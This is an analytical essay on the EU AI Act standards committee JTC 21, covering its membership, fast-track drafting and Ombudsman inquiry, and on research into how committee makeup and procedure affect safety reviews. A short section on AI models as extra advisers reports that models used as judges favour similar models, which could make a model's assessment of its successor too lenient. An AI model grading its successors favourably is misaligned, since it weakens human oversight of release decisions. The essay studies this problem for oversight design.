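JTC 21's standards for the EU AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Its members settle what counts as adequate risk management or human oversight in those systems. They don't decide whether a particular model is safe to release, and general-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

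### From request to citation

The procedure for writing standards to support an EU law begins when the European Commission asks the European standards bodies for the technical detail that the law leaves out. For example, the AI Act says that the risk remaining in a high-risk system must be "acceptable", and somebody has to work out what a company must do to show that. The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and issued a new version of the request in 2025. It described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

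JTC 21 divides the drafting among five working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Each group works through its members' comments on a draft, which can take a long time. In December 2025, the risk management group was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

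A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, collect comments and vote on the draft. Anyone in a member country can comment without joining one. The national bodies then normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text. If it passes, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. EU governments and the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

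When the EU cites a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, which gives the standard its legal weight. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that its system meets the law. Companies assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, so the standard may be the most detailed test they face. In a 2016 case involving the firm James Elliott Construction, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024, it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

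Standards bodies try to work by consensus, which doesn't require everyone to agree. ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Under that definition, a lone objector can't block a text, but a whole affected group, such as consumers, should be able to. The convenor, who runs a working group's meetings, judges whether its members have reached consensus. People who have stopped objecting may still disagree, so a consensus text is poor evidence of what members privately think.

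### Who sits on JTC 21

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published its own count of the JTC 21 committee in *Bias baked in*. Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they worked on JTC 21, then adding others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles clearly described as involved.

| Type of member | Number | Share |
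|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38 per cent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 per cent |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16 per cent |
| Civil society | 13 | 9 per cent |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20 per cent |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of these companies had only one representative. Nearly a quarter came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

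This method misses members who don't mention the committee online. It may overstate the share of consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership because they are looking for clients, though the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reported more than 200 registered experts and acknowledged that industry was still in the majority. It called this majority "a functional feature" of standards, which are highly technical and need input from industry.

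A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different picture, based on a survey of JTC 21 that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had run in spring 2025. The Commission said that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants replied to the survey.

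The two counts may be compatible. If many consultants described themselves as independents, the first count would include them in industry and the second would not. Without its 24 consultants, industry's share in the first count falls from 55 per cent to 38 per cent.

Counting the people who didn't reply to the survey could also change the result. Suppose 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, belonged to the four groups the Commission named. If all 49 people who didn't reply worked for industry, those groups would make up 38 per cent of the committee. If none of them did, the share would be 63 per cent. The Commission's figure combines civil society with three other groups, so it can't show whether civil society's share has risen above 9 per cent.

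### Who has the time and staff to take part

A membership list doesn't show who drafts clauses every week and who only reads the occasional email. Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. They weren't a random sample, and several spoke anonymously. One was Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, who said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

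A company with offices in several countries can pay to join the national standards body in each and send an expert from each to JTC 21. One interviewee saw people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel costs. An interviewee from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

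The national committees that decide how each country votes show the same pattern. Industry made up more than half of the French AI committee, and civil society made up 4 per cent. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present their country's agreed position.

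EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a right to take part in standards work but not to vote. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, the consumer organisation, and €366,000 to ETUC, the trade union organisation, but that money has to cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part.

These organisations have more influence than their numbers suggest, because a few persistent people can matter a great deal if only five are writing a draft. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts.

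### The small drafting group

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October, the technical boards that oversee all CEN and CENELEC committees adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

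Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions, according to the November 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The chair then prepared an implementation plan intended to take those concerns into account.

CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said they had consulted the four stakeholder organisations. They also pointed out that the working groups would still see every draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. This defence addresses the charge of secrecy better than the loss of influence. Working group members normally decide what the draft says, but under these measures they comment on a text that a smaller group has already finished.

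Skipping the formal vote could matter more. CEN and CENELEC said that when they skip it, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out during the enquiry that a required test misses a common type of failure, the first version could still be published with that test. Once the Commission had cited that version, companies could rely on it until a revision appeared. However, the calendar presented to JTC 21 in November included meetings to resolve comments, under strict time limits, so the chair's plan may have softened this rule.

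The case for the small drafting group depends on what caused the delay. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, it was sensible to bring together the few people with the right skills. But Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees described a dispute that held up work on quality management for more than a year. US technology companies wanted to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and others thought it didn't fit the AI Act. If disagreements like this caused most of the delay, a small group would save time mainly by excluding some of the people who disagreed.

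Choosing experts who were already active also preserved any imbalance in who was able to be active. The group might still have been mixed, since the civil society members were active too. If a handful of people were already doing the writing, the boards may only have made that arrangement official.

### What happened to the drafts

The quality management standard is an awkward comparison for the boards, because the ordinary working group unanimously agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. The members had settled the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 by going through it line by line, keeping what fitted European law and departing from the rest. The draft was the first from the Commission's request to reach public enquiry, and by July 2026 it had been published as EN 18286.

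That same July, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment were still under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. JTC 21 had also rearranged its planned trustworthiness standard so that logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part instead of sharing one.

The small drafting group received the drafts that were already furthest behind, so it would be unfair to conclude that open working groups are faster. But EN 18286 shows that a working group whose members have opposed interests can reach agreement, though it may need more than a year.

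The Commission acted as an outside check throughout. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Later that year, officials told the cybersecurity group that its draft needed several improvements, and the drafters began a thorough rewrite. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry.

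### Does the argument from urgency still hold?

As of October 2025, most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Even on the boards' accelerated timetable, companies would have had to comply with the law for some months before the standards were ready. Anyone who objected in principle to the small drafting group could still have accepted it as better than a longer delay.

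A month later, the Commission proposed to delay those duties until standards and other support were in place. EU governments gave final approval to the changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

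The case for skipping the formal vote is now weaker, because a standard published at the end of 2026 would arrive eleven months before the first duties apply, instead of four or five months after. Drafters could use some of that time to address comments from the enquiry before publication.

There are still reasons to hurry. The Commission has to assess and cite each standard, and companies need time to change their products and records. Several standards were still drafts in July 2026, so a further delay could use up the extra time. The boards should also be judged on what they knew in October 2025, when the legal deadline was still August 2026. It is fairer to ask whether an exceptional measure should lapse once the emergency that justified it has eased.

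### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing experts' employers, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She sent the Commission detailed questions about its role in monitoring the standards and decided to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

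The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely, and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But it said that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that the membership list on their internal platform shows, for each expert, only the national body that appointed them. If so, the Commission's 2025 statement that industry was in the majority was probably based on an impression rather than a count. The Commission also argued that the court's ruling on public access applied only to standards already cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

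Its main objection to expert-group rules was that members would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest. That would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to copy that rule, but a weaker one for keeping members' employers secret, because publishing who pays a member doesn't exclude anyone.

Anjinho wasn't satisfied on transparency. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that the court had not decided whether the public should be able to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

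The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force an institution to act, so the effect of the request depends on what the Commission does next.

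A public list of employers would settle the dispute over the two counts. Published minutes could be more useful for studying drift, because they would show which arguments members had heard. But members might be less willing to change their minds if an employer or client could read about every concession.

### SC 42 and the American balance rule

Many European standards start out as international ones. The AI committee at ISO and IEC, SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48. National standards bodies hold the votes there too. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia convened some of its working groups. People who had worked in both committees described SC 42 as far less diverse than JTC 21. There were no recent membership figures to confirm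 this, but taking part is hard for small organisations. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend in person when SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025.

SC 42's definition of risk shows how people can share an assumption without noticing it. ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said the ISO definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights, and that nobody on SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 began working under the AI Act. JTC 21's wider membership may have exposed the problem, but JTC 21 also had the Act to compare the definition with. SC 42's members might have spotted the mismatch themselves if they had made the same comparison.

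The United States limits imbalance more directly. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards. It asks them to sort the members of each voting committee into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Under its traditional test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. An organisation that fails the test must try to recruit from the missing groups.

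Companies made up 38 per cent of JTC 21's members in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, even without the consultants. That share would exceed the limit if JTC 21 had to meet the safety test. Companies might pass if hospitals and banks that buy AI systems counted as users and only developers counted as producers, so the result depends heavily on who draws the categories. A limit on JTC 21's experts wouldn't change its votes, which belong to the national bodies, so the EU would have to apply the limit to the national committees as well.

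An ANSI-style limit would avoid the Commission's objection to expert-group rules, because it restricts how many seats an interest can hold without banning anyone for having that interest. The EU may soon have a chance to consider such a limit, because the Commission has proposed replacing the current law on European standards, which Adach (2026) welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The proposals are meant to make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Including more small companies would make industry's contribution more varied, but it wouldn't give consumers or workers a larger share.

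### Shared interests and shared opinions

All these counts and limits group people by employer, while the research on group polarization groups them by opinion, and the two groupings can differ. DEKRA, a German company that tests and certifies products, had two people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them as corporate members alongside Microsoft's, but a certification company may profit from strict requirements that a developer would rather avoid. Colleagues at the same developer may also disagree.

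People with opposed interests can share an opinion too. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to focus more on the process a company follows than on its results. A union representative and a company lawyer who have both spent years in standards work may take that approach for granted. If so, the members of a committee with a balanced mix of employers could still agree that a documented procedure is enough, and they might become more certain of this as they talked.

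The seven colleagues with the same line manager pose a different problem. If they are following a company position, discussion may not change what they say, so their agreement isn't drift. It can still mislead the convenor, who hears seven opinions when there may be only one independent judgement. Publishing their employer's name would help here, but would do little about a shared belief in procedures.

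People who share an interest may also share an opinion. Hallensleben said that many of those involved preferred standards built around best practice to enforceable requirements. If most members of a working group started with that preference, then on the composition view, discussion would make the draft more lenient than the typical member first wanted. The dispute over quality management doesn't fit this prediction, since the companies that wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 didn't get what they asked for. But it is a poor test of discussion among like-minded people, because there were opposed camps and the Commission was watching closely.

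The October 2025 measures also do not show that the small drafting group drifted, since nobody outside the group knows what its members thought of the six drafts beforehand. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act effectively hands standards bodies political decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable. No test can settle such questions, but JTC 21 could look for drift on them by polling members privately before and after they discuss how strict a disputed clause should be. Sorting the answers first by employer and then by starting opinion would show which better predicted the change.

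## Does changing who is in the room help?

Critics of JTC 21 want it to include more people from civil society, and two US states required OpenAI to find another director who isn't on the company's own board. Both ideas are based on the assumption that different people would make better decisions, but people can differ in opinion, expertise, employer or demographic background. A safety researcher on a committee who moves from one AI company to another has a different employer, but might have the same opinion of the committee's tests.

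The experiments on drift grouped people by opinion. The best-known experiments on adding different people to a group varied race, ethnicity or social circle, but none varied members' employers.

### Two Black jurors out of six

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, showed 29 mock juries a half-hour video of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Fourteen juries had six White members, and fifteen had four White members and two Black members. Most participants were on jury duty in Michigan at the time. Each juror gave a private verdict, and then each jury had up to an hour to reach a unanimous one.

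| Average per jury | Racially mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Facts of the case discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The Black jurors' own contributions explain only part of this. White jurors raised an average of 5.3 new facts each in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-White ones, and they made fewer errors in mixed juries. Before anyone had discussed the case, 34 per cent of White jurors in mixed juries privately voted guilty, compared with 51 per cent in all-White juries. The jurors could see who else was in their group, and Sommers suggests that this made White jurors in mixed juries more careful to avoid prejudice.

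That explanation would limit what an AI company can learn from the result, because reviewers of a hacking test have little reason to worry about seeming racist. Sommers also suggests that White jurors felt more accountable because they expected to justify themselves to a diverse group. If so, an unfamiliar colleague of any kind might make reviewers prepare more carefully. The experiment can't show whether mixed juries reached better verdicts, since only one jury convicted and nobody could check which verdict was right.

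### An outsider joins after five minutes

Katherine Phillips and two colleagues gave groups a murder mystery, a puzzle with a right answer. *Diverse Teams Feel Less Comfortable — and That’s Why They Perform Better* (Rock, Grant and Grey, 2016) describes the procedure. Members of fraternities and sororities, American student societies that inspire strong loyalty, studied the clues and then discussed them in groups of three from the same society. Five minutes later a fourth person joined, either from that society or a different one.

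When none of the original three members had already found the culprit, 60 per cent of groups got the right answer after an outsider joined, compared with 29 per cent after an insider joined. Yet the groups with an outsider were less confident and thought they had worked together less well. This result and the Finnish discussions of Swedish both suggest that members' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of a meeting.

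*Embracing the 'socially distinct' outsider* (Kellogg School of Management, 2009) reports that the original members changed their behaviour, while the outsiders didn't necessarily bring new information or ask harder questions. Members who agreed with the outsider took more trouble to explain why, so that their friends wouldn't lump them with the outsider. An outside member of a safety committee might similarly improve a discussion without winning any arguments. But the clues in the study's murder mystery pointed to one culprit, whereas reviewers may never find out whether their estimate of severe harm was right.

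### Ethnically mixed markets

*Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) tested whether mixed groups price shares more accurately. The researchers randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 markets of six traders each. Sixteen markets contained only members of the local ethnic majority, and fourteen included at least one person from a minority. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded by computer without knowing who had made which offer. They had all the information they needed to work out what a share was worth.

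Prices matched true values 58 per cent better in ethnically mixed markets than in single-ethnicity ones. Traders in both kinds of market had been about equally accurate in a test beforehand, but once trading began, those in single-ethnicity markets were more willing to accept inflated offers. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the traders' overconfidence in the judgement of people like themselves.

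Traders' errors also seemed to overlap more in the single-ethnicity markets. This would be the most useful finding for a safety committee, because it suggests that changing a group's membership can reduce correlated errors, but it is also the statistically weakest finding. If diversity had no effect, a difference this large would still appear almost 7 per cent of the time, and researchers normally require less than 5 per cent.

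Varma objects in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles* that all the single-ethnicity markets came from the dominant local group, so we don't know how a market made up entirely of a local minority would have priced the shares. Experimental markets also have a poor replication record. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues used 1,544 participants to retest 17 claims from four prominent studies, and only 3 of the 14 originally significant results held up. FORRT's *Thar SHE Blows?* records that one of the failures was the claim that markets with more women have smaller bubbles. The failures that Huber and colleagues highlight concerned emotions, self-control and gender, not ethnicity, but they are a good reason to repeat Levine's experiment before relying on it.

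### Politically mixed editors

The evidence on differences of opinion comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) estimated editors' politics from how much they had written on pages about American conservatism and liberalism. They then compared the spread of political views among each article's editors with the article's quality, as rated by software that Wikipedia's parent organisation developed. Articles on politics, social issues and even science scored higher when their editors were politically mixed.

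For political articles, a one-unit increase in the spread of views multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19. One unit is the difference between a team that agrees completely and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The spread across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12 per cent.

The editors chose what to work on, so those willing to collaborate with political opponents may already have been better editors. Still, their discussions suggest how disagreement could help. Mixed teams argued for longer about fewer topics, cited Wikipedia's rules more often and were less abusive. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) likewise treats the political divisions among editors of the Serbian Wikipedia as a strength. The result may depend on Wikipedia's rules, and on moderators who can lock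 a page or ban an editor. A committee that adds opponents without an agreed way to settle disputes might argue more without making better decisions.

### Why the average effect is small

Those results are not typical. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. More diverse teams performed slightly better on average, but the correlations for demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all below 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, about 53 per cent of the more diverse half of teams would perform above the median, compared with 47 per cent of the less diverse half.

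One reason may be that the benefits and drawbacks of diversity partly cancel out. A more diverse group brings more information, but its members may also divide into "us" and "them". A meta-analysis of 38,304 teams by Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found more of this social sorting in demographically diverse teams.

The links were somewhat more positive for complex tasks and those that needed creativity, which is mildly encouraging for safety reviews. However, "cognitive diversity" in this research covers characteristics such as personality and education, and two people with different personalities and degrees may still agree that a particular model is safe. So a small average effect doesn't tell us how much a committee would gain by including people who disagree about whether the model it is reviewing is safe.

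### Why one dissenter is weak

Solomon Asch's line-judgment experiments, in which people often gave in to a unanimous majority, help explain why the number of dissenters matters. When Asch had one other person give the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Even a partner who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong made people more independent. When the partner joined the majority halfway through, participants started to conform again.

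Sommers used two Black jurors instead of one because research he cites suggests that a lone member of a minority is more likely to stay quiet and less likely to keep up the steady pressure that can change a majority's mind. In Shi's survey, lone Wikipedia editors who tried to correct articles maintained by a like-minded group got into more bitter disputes, which often ended in a ban.

A company that wants authentic dissent should appoint at least two people who are likely to disagree with the rest, even though experienced safety researchers may resist group pressure better than Asch's students did, and lone judges on the appeals courts seem to have shifted a few decisions. The appointees don't need to have the same worry. If one doubts the biology tests and the other doubts the cybersecurity safeguards, each still shows the other that the committee isn't unanimous.

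### Lots, rotation and outside reviewers

Drawing members by lot prevents an executive from leaving out the most worried reviewer, but it doesn't guarantee a mixed committee. Suppose a company has forty qualified reviewers, ten of whom are worried about a model. If it draws five at random, more than one committee in five will contain no worried member, and about two in five will contain only one. The company could instead draw two people from the worried ten and three from the other thirty, but it would first have to ask all forty for their opinions. A lottery also can't help much if the company has already hired forty people who think alike.

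Rotation brings in people who haven't grown used to the committee's assumptions. *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?* reports a field experiment in which new hires led public-sector teams to reflect more on their work and goals, whether or not the hires shared the team's usual educational background. But existing staff rated newcomers from other educational backgrounds as less competent, even though those newcomers performed just as well. A lawyer who joins a committee of engineers might face the same prejudice.

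Replacing the whole committee at once would also lose useful knowledge, such as which safeguards failed last year. Staggered terms would keep some of it. If members could serve only one term, executives couldn't use reappointment to reward agreeable reviewers, but the committee would also lose its best members when their terms ended.

External reviewers work for a different employer but, even under Anthropic's rules, may think much like the company's own staff. They are most useful when they write down their estimates before talking to those staff, because their judgement can't then have shifted along with the committee's. A large gap between their estimates and the committee's would give the board something specific to investigate.

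### What a more mixed committee costs

The mixed juries took about twelve minutes longer, which would be a minor delay before a major release. But a standards committee that meets for years could lose much more time.

Conflict is harder to dismiss. Phillips herself, in an article on the Association for Psychological Science website, lists discomfort, rougher interactions and a lack of trust among the possible effects of social diversity. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, whether the conflict was over the task, personalities, procedures or status. A mixed committee is supposed to produce arguments about the task, but their effect on performance is uncertain. A 2003 meta-analysis found a clear negative relationship, while a larger meta-analysis in 2012 found almost none. Conflict also may not be the cause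 of poor performance, since teams that are already failing may argue more.

Each new member could also leak dangerous details or commercial secrets. If every reader independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a file, going from five readers to ten would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. A company could limit the most dangerous material to a few members, but the others would have to rely on those members' account of it.

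### AI models as extra advisers

Adding an AI model to a review is much cheaper than adding a person, so a company could ask five models from different developers. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

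Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A company that asks its current model to assess the next one could therefore get too favourable an assessment. Developers have since released much more capable models. If the trend has continued, those models' errors overlap even more, and adding a fifth model to four others may add little independent judgement, much like adding another expert who trained in the same laboratory.

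Letting the models talk to each other could make this worse. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had AI agents repeatedly meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. Whole groups settled on a shared name without central instruction. Some groups consistently favoured one name even though individual agents had shown no preference for it at the start. Choosing a name is very different from judging a risk, and the agents had an incentive to agree. Still, a committee that consults several models should collect their answers separately before they see each other's.

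The largest effect may come before the committee meets, when an AI model drafts the risk analysis that its members will read. Suppose the draft leaves out one way a safeguard could fail. Five reviewers with different employers and opinions may all overlook it because they started from the same document. To reduce this risk, two reviewers could work from the original test results and list their own concerns before reading the draft.

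A committee of people can benefit from consulting a model that notices failures they miss, even if every other model would notice the same ones. The company could measure this by giving old files with known flaws to its reviewers and several models, then recording which flaws each found. It is less clear whether a model's objection would encourage a hesitant reviewer to speak up, the way human partners encouraged participants in Asch's experiments.

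### One safety expert on a board committee

Suppose four directors put the chance of severe harm from a model at 2, 3, 3 and 4 per cent. A safety expert then joins them and puts it at 15 per cent. The average rises from 3 to 5.4 per cent, but the median stays at 3. If the committee votes on whether the risk is below 10 per cent, the expert loses four to one.

The expert will therefore have to persuade the other directors or show them new evidence. Argument alone did little to change views in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, so the expert might do better to ask for a test whose result everyone can check. The other directors may also read the evidence more carefully with an expert in the room, as the students in Phillips's study seem to have done when a newcomer joined them. But those newcomers were outsiders, and a board may get less of that benefit if it appoints an expert its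 members already know and like.

An expert who has published an estimate, as Paul Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's committee, would find it harder to drop that estimate quietly under pressure, but could also find it harder to change it for good reasons. A second expert wouldn't win the vote in this example either, but would make it easier for the first to keep objecting. If the board has only one seat to fill, it could let the expert bring an independent adviser with access to the same evidence.

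### Civil-society seats without staff or votes

In Sommers's jury study, the two Black jurors had the same evidence as the other jurors, and each could block a verdict because the jury had to be unanimous. Civil-society organisations in European standards work have small budgets and no vote, so the study is weak evidence of what including them on these terms would achieve.

Such a member can become a token, whose presence the organisers cite as proof of balance but whose objections they can ignore. This could be worse than leaving the seat empty if it makes a one-sided standard look as though everyone agreed to it. Reserving a seat also doesn't ensure that its holder speaks only for the affected group. Some patient representatives at the FDA, for example, have had ties to the drug industry.

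A civil-society member may be able to stop a committee from claiming consensus even without a vote, but needs time to read drafts, technical help to propose alternative wording, and a convenor who answers objections in writing. Paying for staff to support that member might therefore help more than adding another seat.

Asch's results also bear on where to send people. An organisation with five experts could send one to each of JTC 21's five working groups, but none would have a colleague from their own organisation in the group. It could instead send two to each of the two most important groups and one to a third, but it would then have nobody in the other two. The consumer and trade union organisations could avoid some of that loss by agreeing who covers which groups, so that their experts more often have an ally with them.

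## Does changing how the committee works help?

A company may need months to recruit two reviewers likely to disagree with the rest, but its existing committee can change how it discusses a model at the next meeting. The chair could collect opinions in a different order, hide who holds them, appoint a critic or require more votes. Some of these changes stop members from copying one another, while others bring out facts that only one person knows.

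### Facts that nobody mentions

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to release a model or delay it. All three know the same four reasons for release and the same one reason for delay. Each also knows two reasons for delay that the others don't, because one ran the hacking tests, one spoke to the outside testers and one read the incident reports. Each reviewer counts four reasons for release and three for delay, so all three lean towards release. Together, though, they know seven reasons for delay and only four for release.

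Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group's combined information favours one option, but each member's share favours another. Discussion ought to help, since each reviewer could hear four new reasons for delay and no new ones for release.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that groups usually don't pool information that only some members have. Groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83 per cent of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, only 18 per cent did. In one version, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards, so discussion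 spread a mistake that the members together had the information to correct.

Probability explains part of this. If each of three reviewers has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know has a 78 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 40 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Among the groups with divided information, all seven that chose the strongest candidate happened to include at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start. This is slight evidence for appointing dissenters in pairs.

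Later research supports the basic finding. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups that brought out more of their members' private facts made better decisions (a correlation of 0.56, which is large for this kind of research). The share of discussion spent on those facts mattered less (0.25). A committee should therefore bring up every private fact at least once, even if it doesn't discuss each one for long.

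These experiments have a built-in bias, because researchers design hidden profiles so that the private facts point to the best answer. In a real committee, a private fact may be wrong or trivial. Release decisions are also matters of judgement, which may make committees more likely to overlook private facts. Stasser and Stewart suggested in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* that groups may overlook fewer of them when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. A committee could therefore split "Is the model safe?" into smaller questions that a test can settle, such as whether a filter still works in long conversations.

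### Evidence before opinions

A committee that starts by asking members for their verdicts may never discuss the evidence. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that exchanged facts before preferences solved a hidden profile 40 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for groups that started with preferences. In a related experiment, people who knew nothing about their colleagues' preferences found the best option 61 per cent of the time, while those given made-up information about those preferences found it 28 per cent of the time.

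After committee members give private estimates, the chair should circulate the evidence behind them before the figures. Revealing the figures first, even without names, would show everyone which way the majority leans.

The same reasoning suggests that the most senior person should speak last, because colleagues have an extra motive to agree with someone who controls their pay. The evidence is indirect, since the students in these experiments had no boss in the room. If an executive has already announced a launch date, colleagues will know their view even if they speak last.

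A secret ballot reduces the pressure to agree, but it can't correct a one-sided discussion. It also lets members vote against a release without telling anyone what worries them. If the chair counts two unexpected votes against, they could reopen the discussion and invite written reasons before announcing a decision.

Other simple changes have helped groups solve hidden profiles. Groups did better when members knew who had information about what, when they had to rank every option instead of naming a favourite, and when they made a specific plan to review the advantages of the options they didn't favour before deciding. Telling groups that they would answer to an outside audience didn't improve their decisions or their exchange of information. This is weak evidence against the authority view, although an experimental audience has much less power than a company's board.

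### Delphi rounds and exchanged estimates

The Delphi method replaces most of the meeting with writing. A coordinator collects anonymous estimates and reasons from each expert, sends everyone a summary and asks for revised estimates, usually for two or three rounds. The final answer is normally the median or average of the last round. Because the estimates are anonymous, members can change their minds without losing face and can't tell which figure came from the chief scientist.

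In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with ordinary discussion groups. The Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. They were also more accurate than the simple average of people's separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But Delphi did not consistently outperform other structured methods, and many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions.

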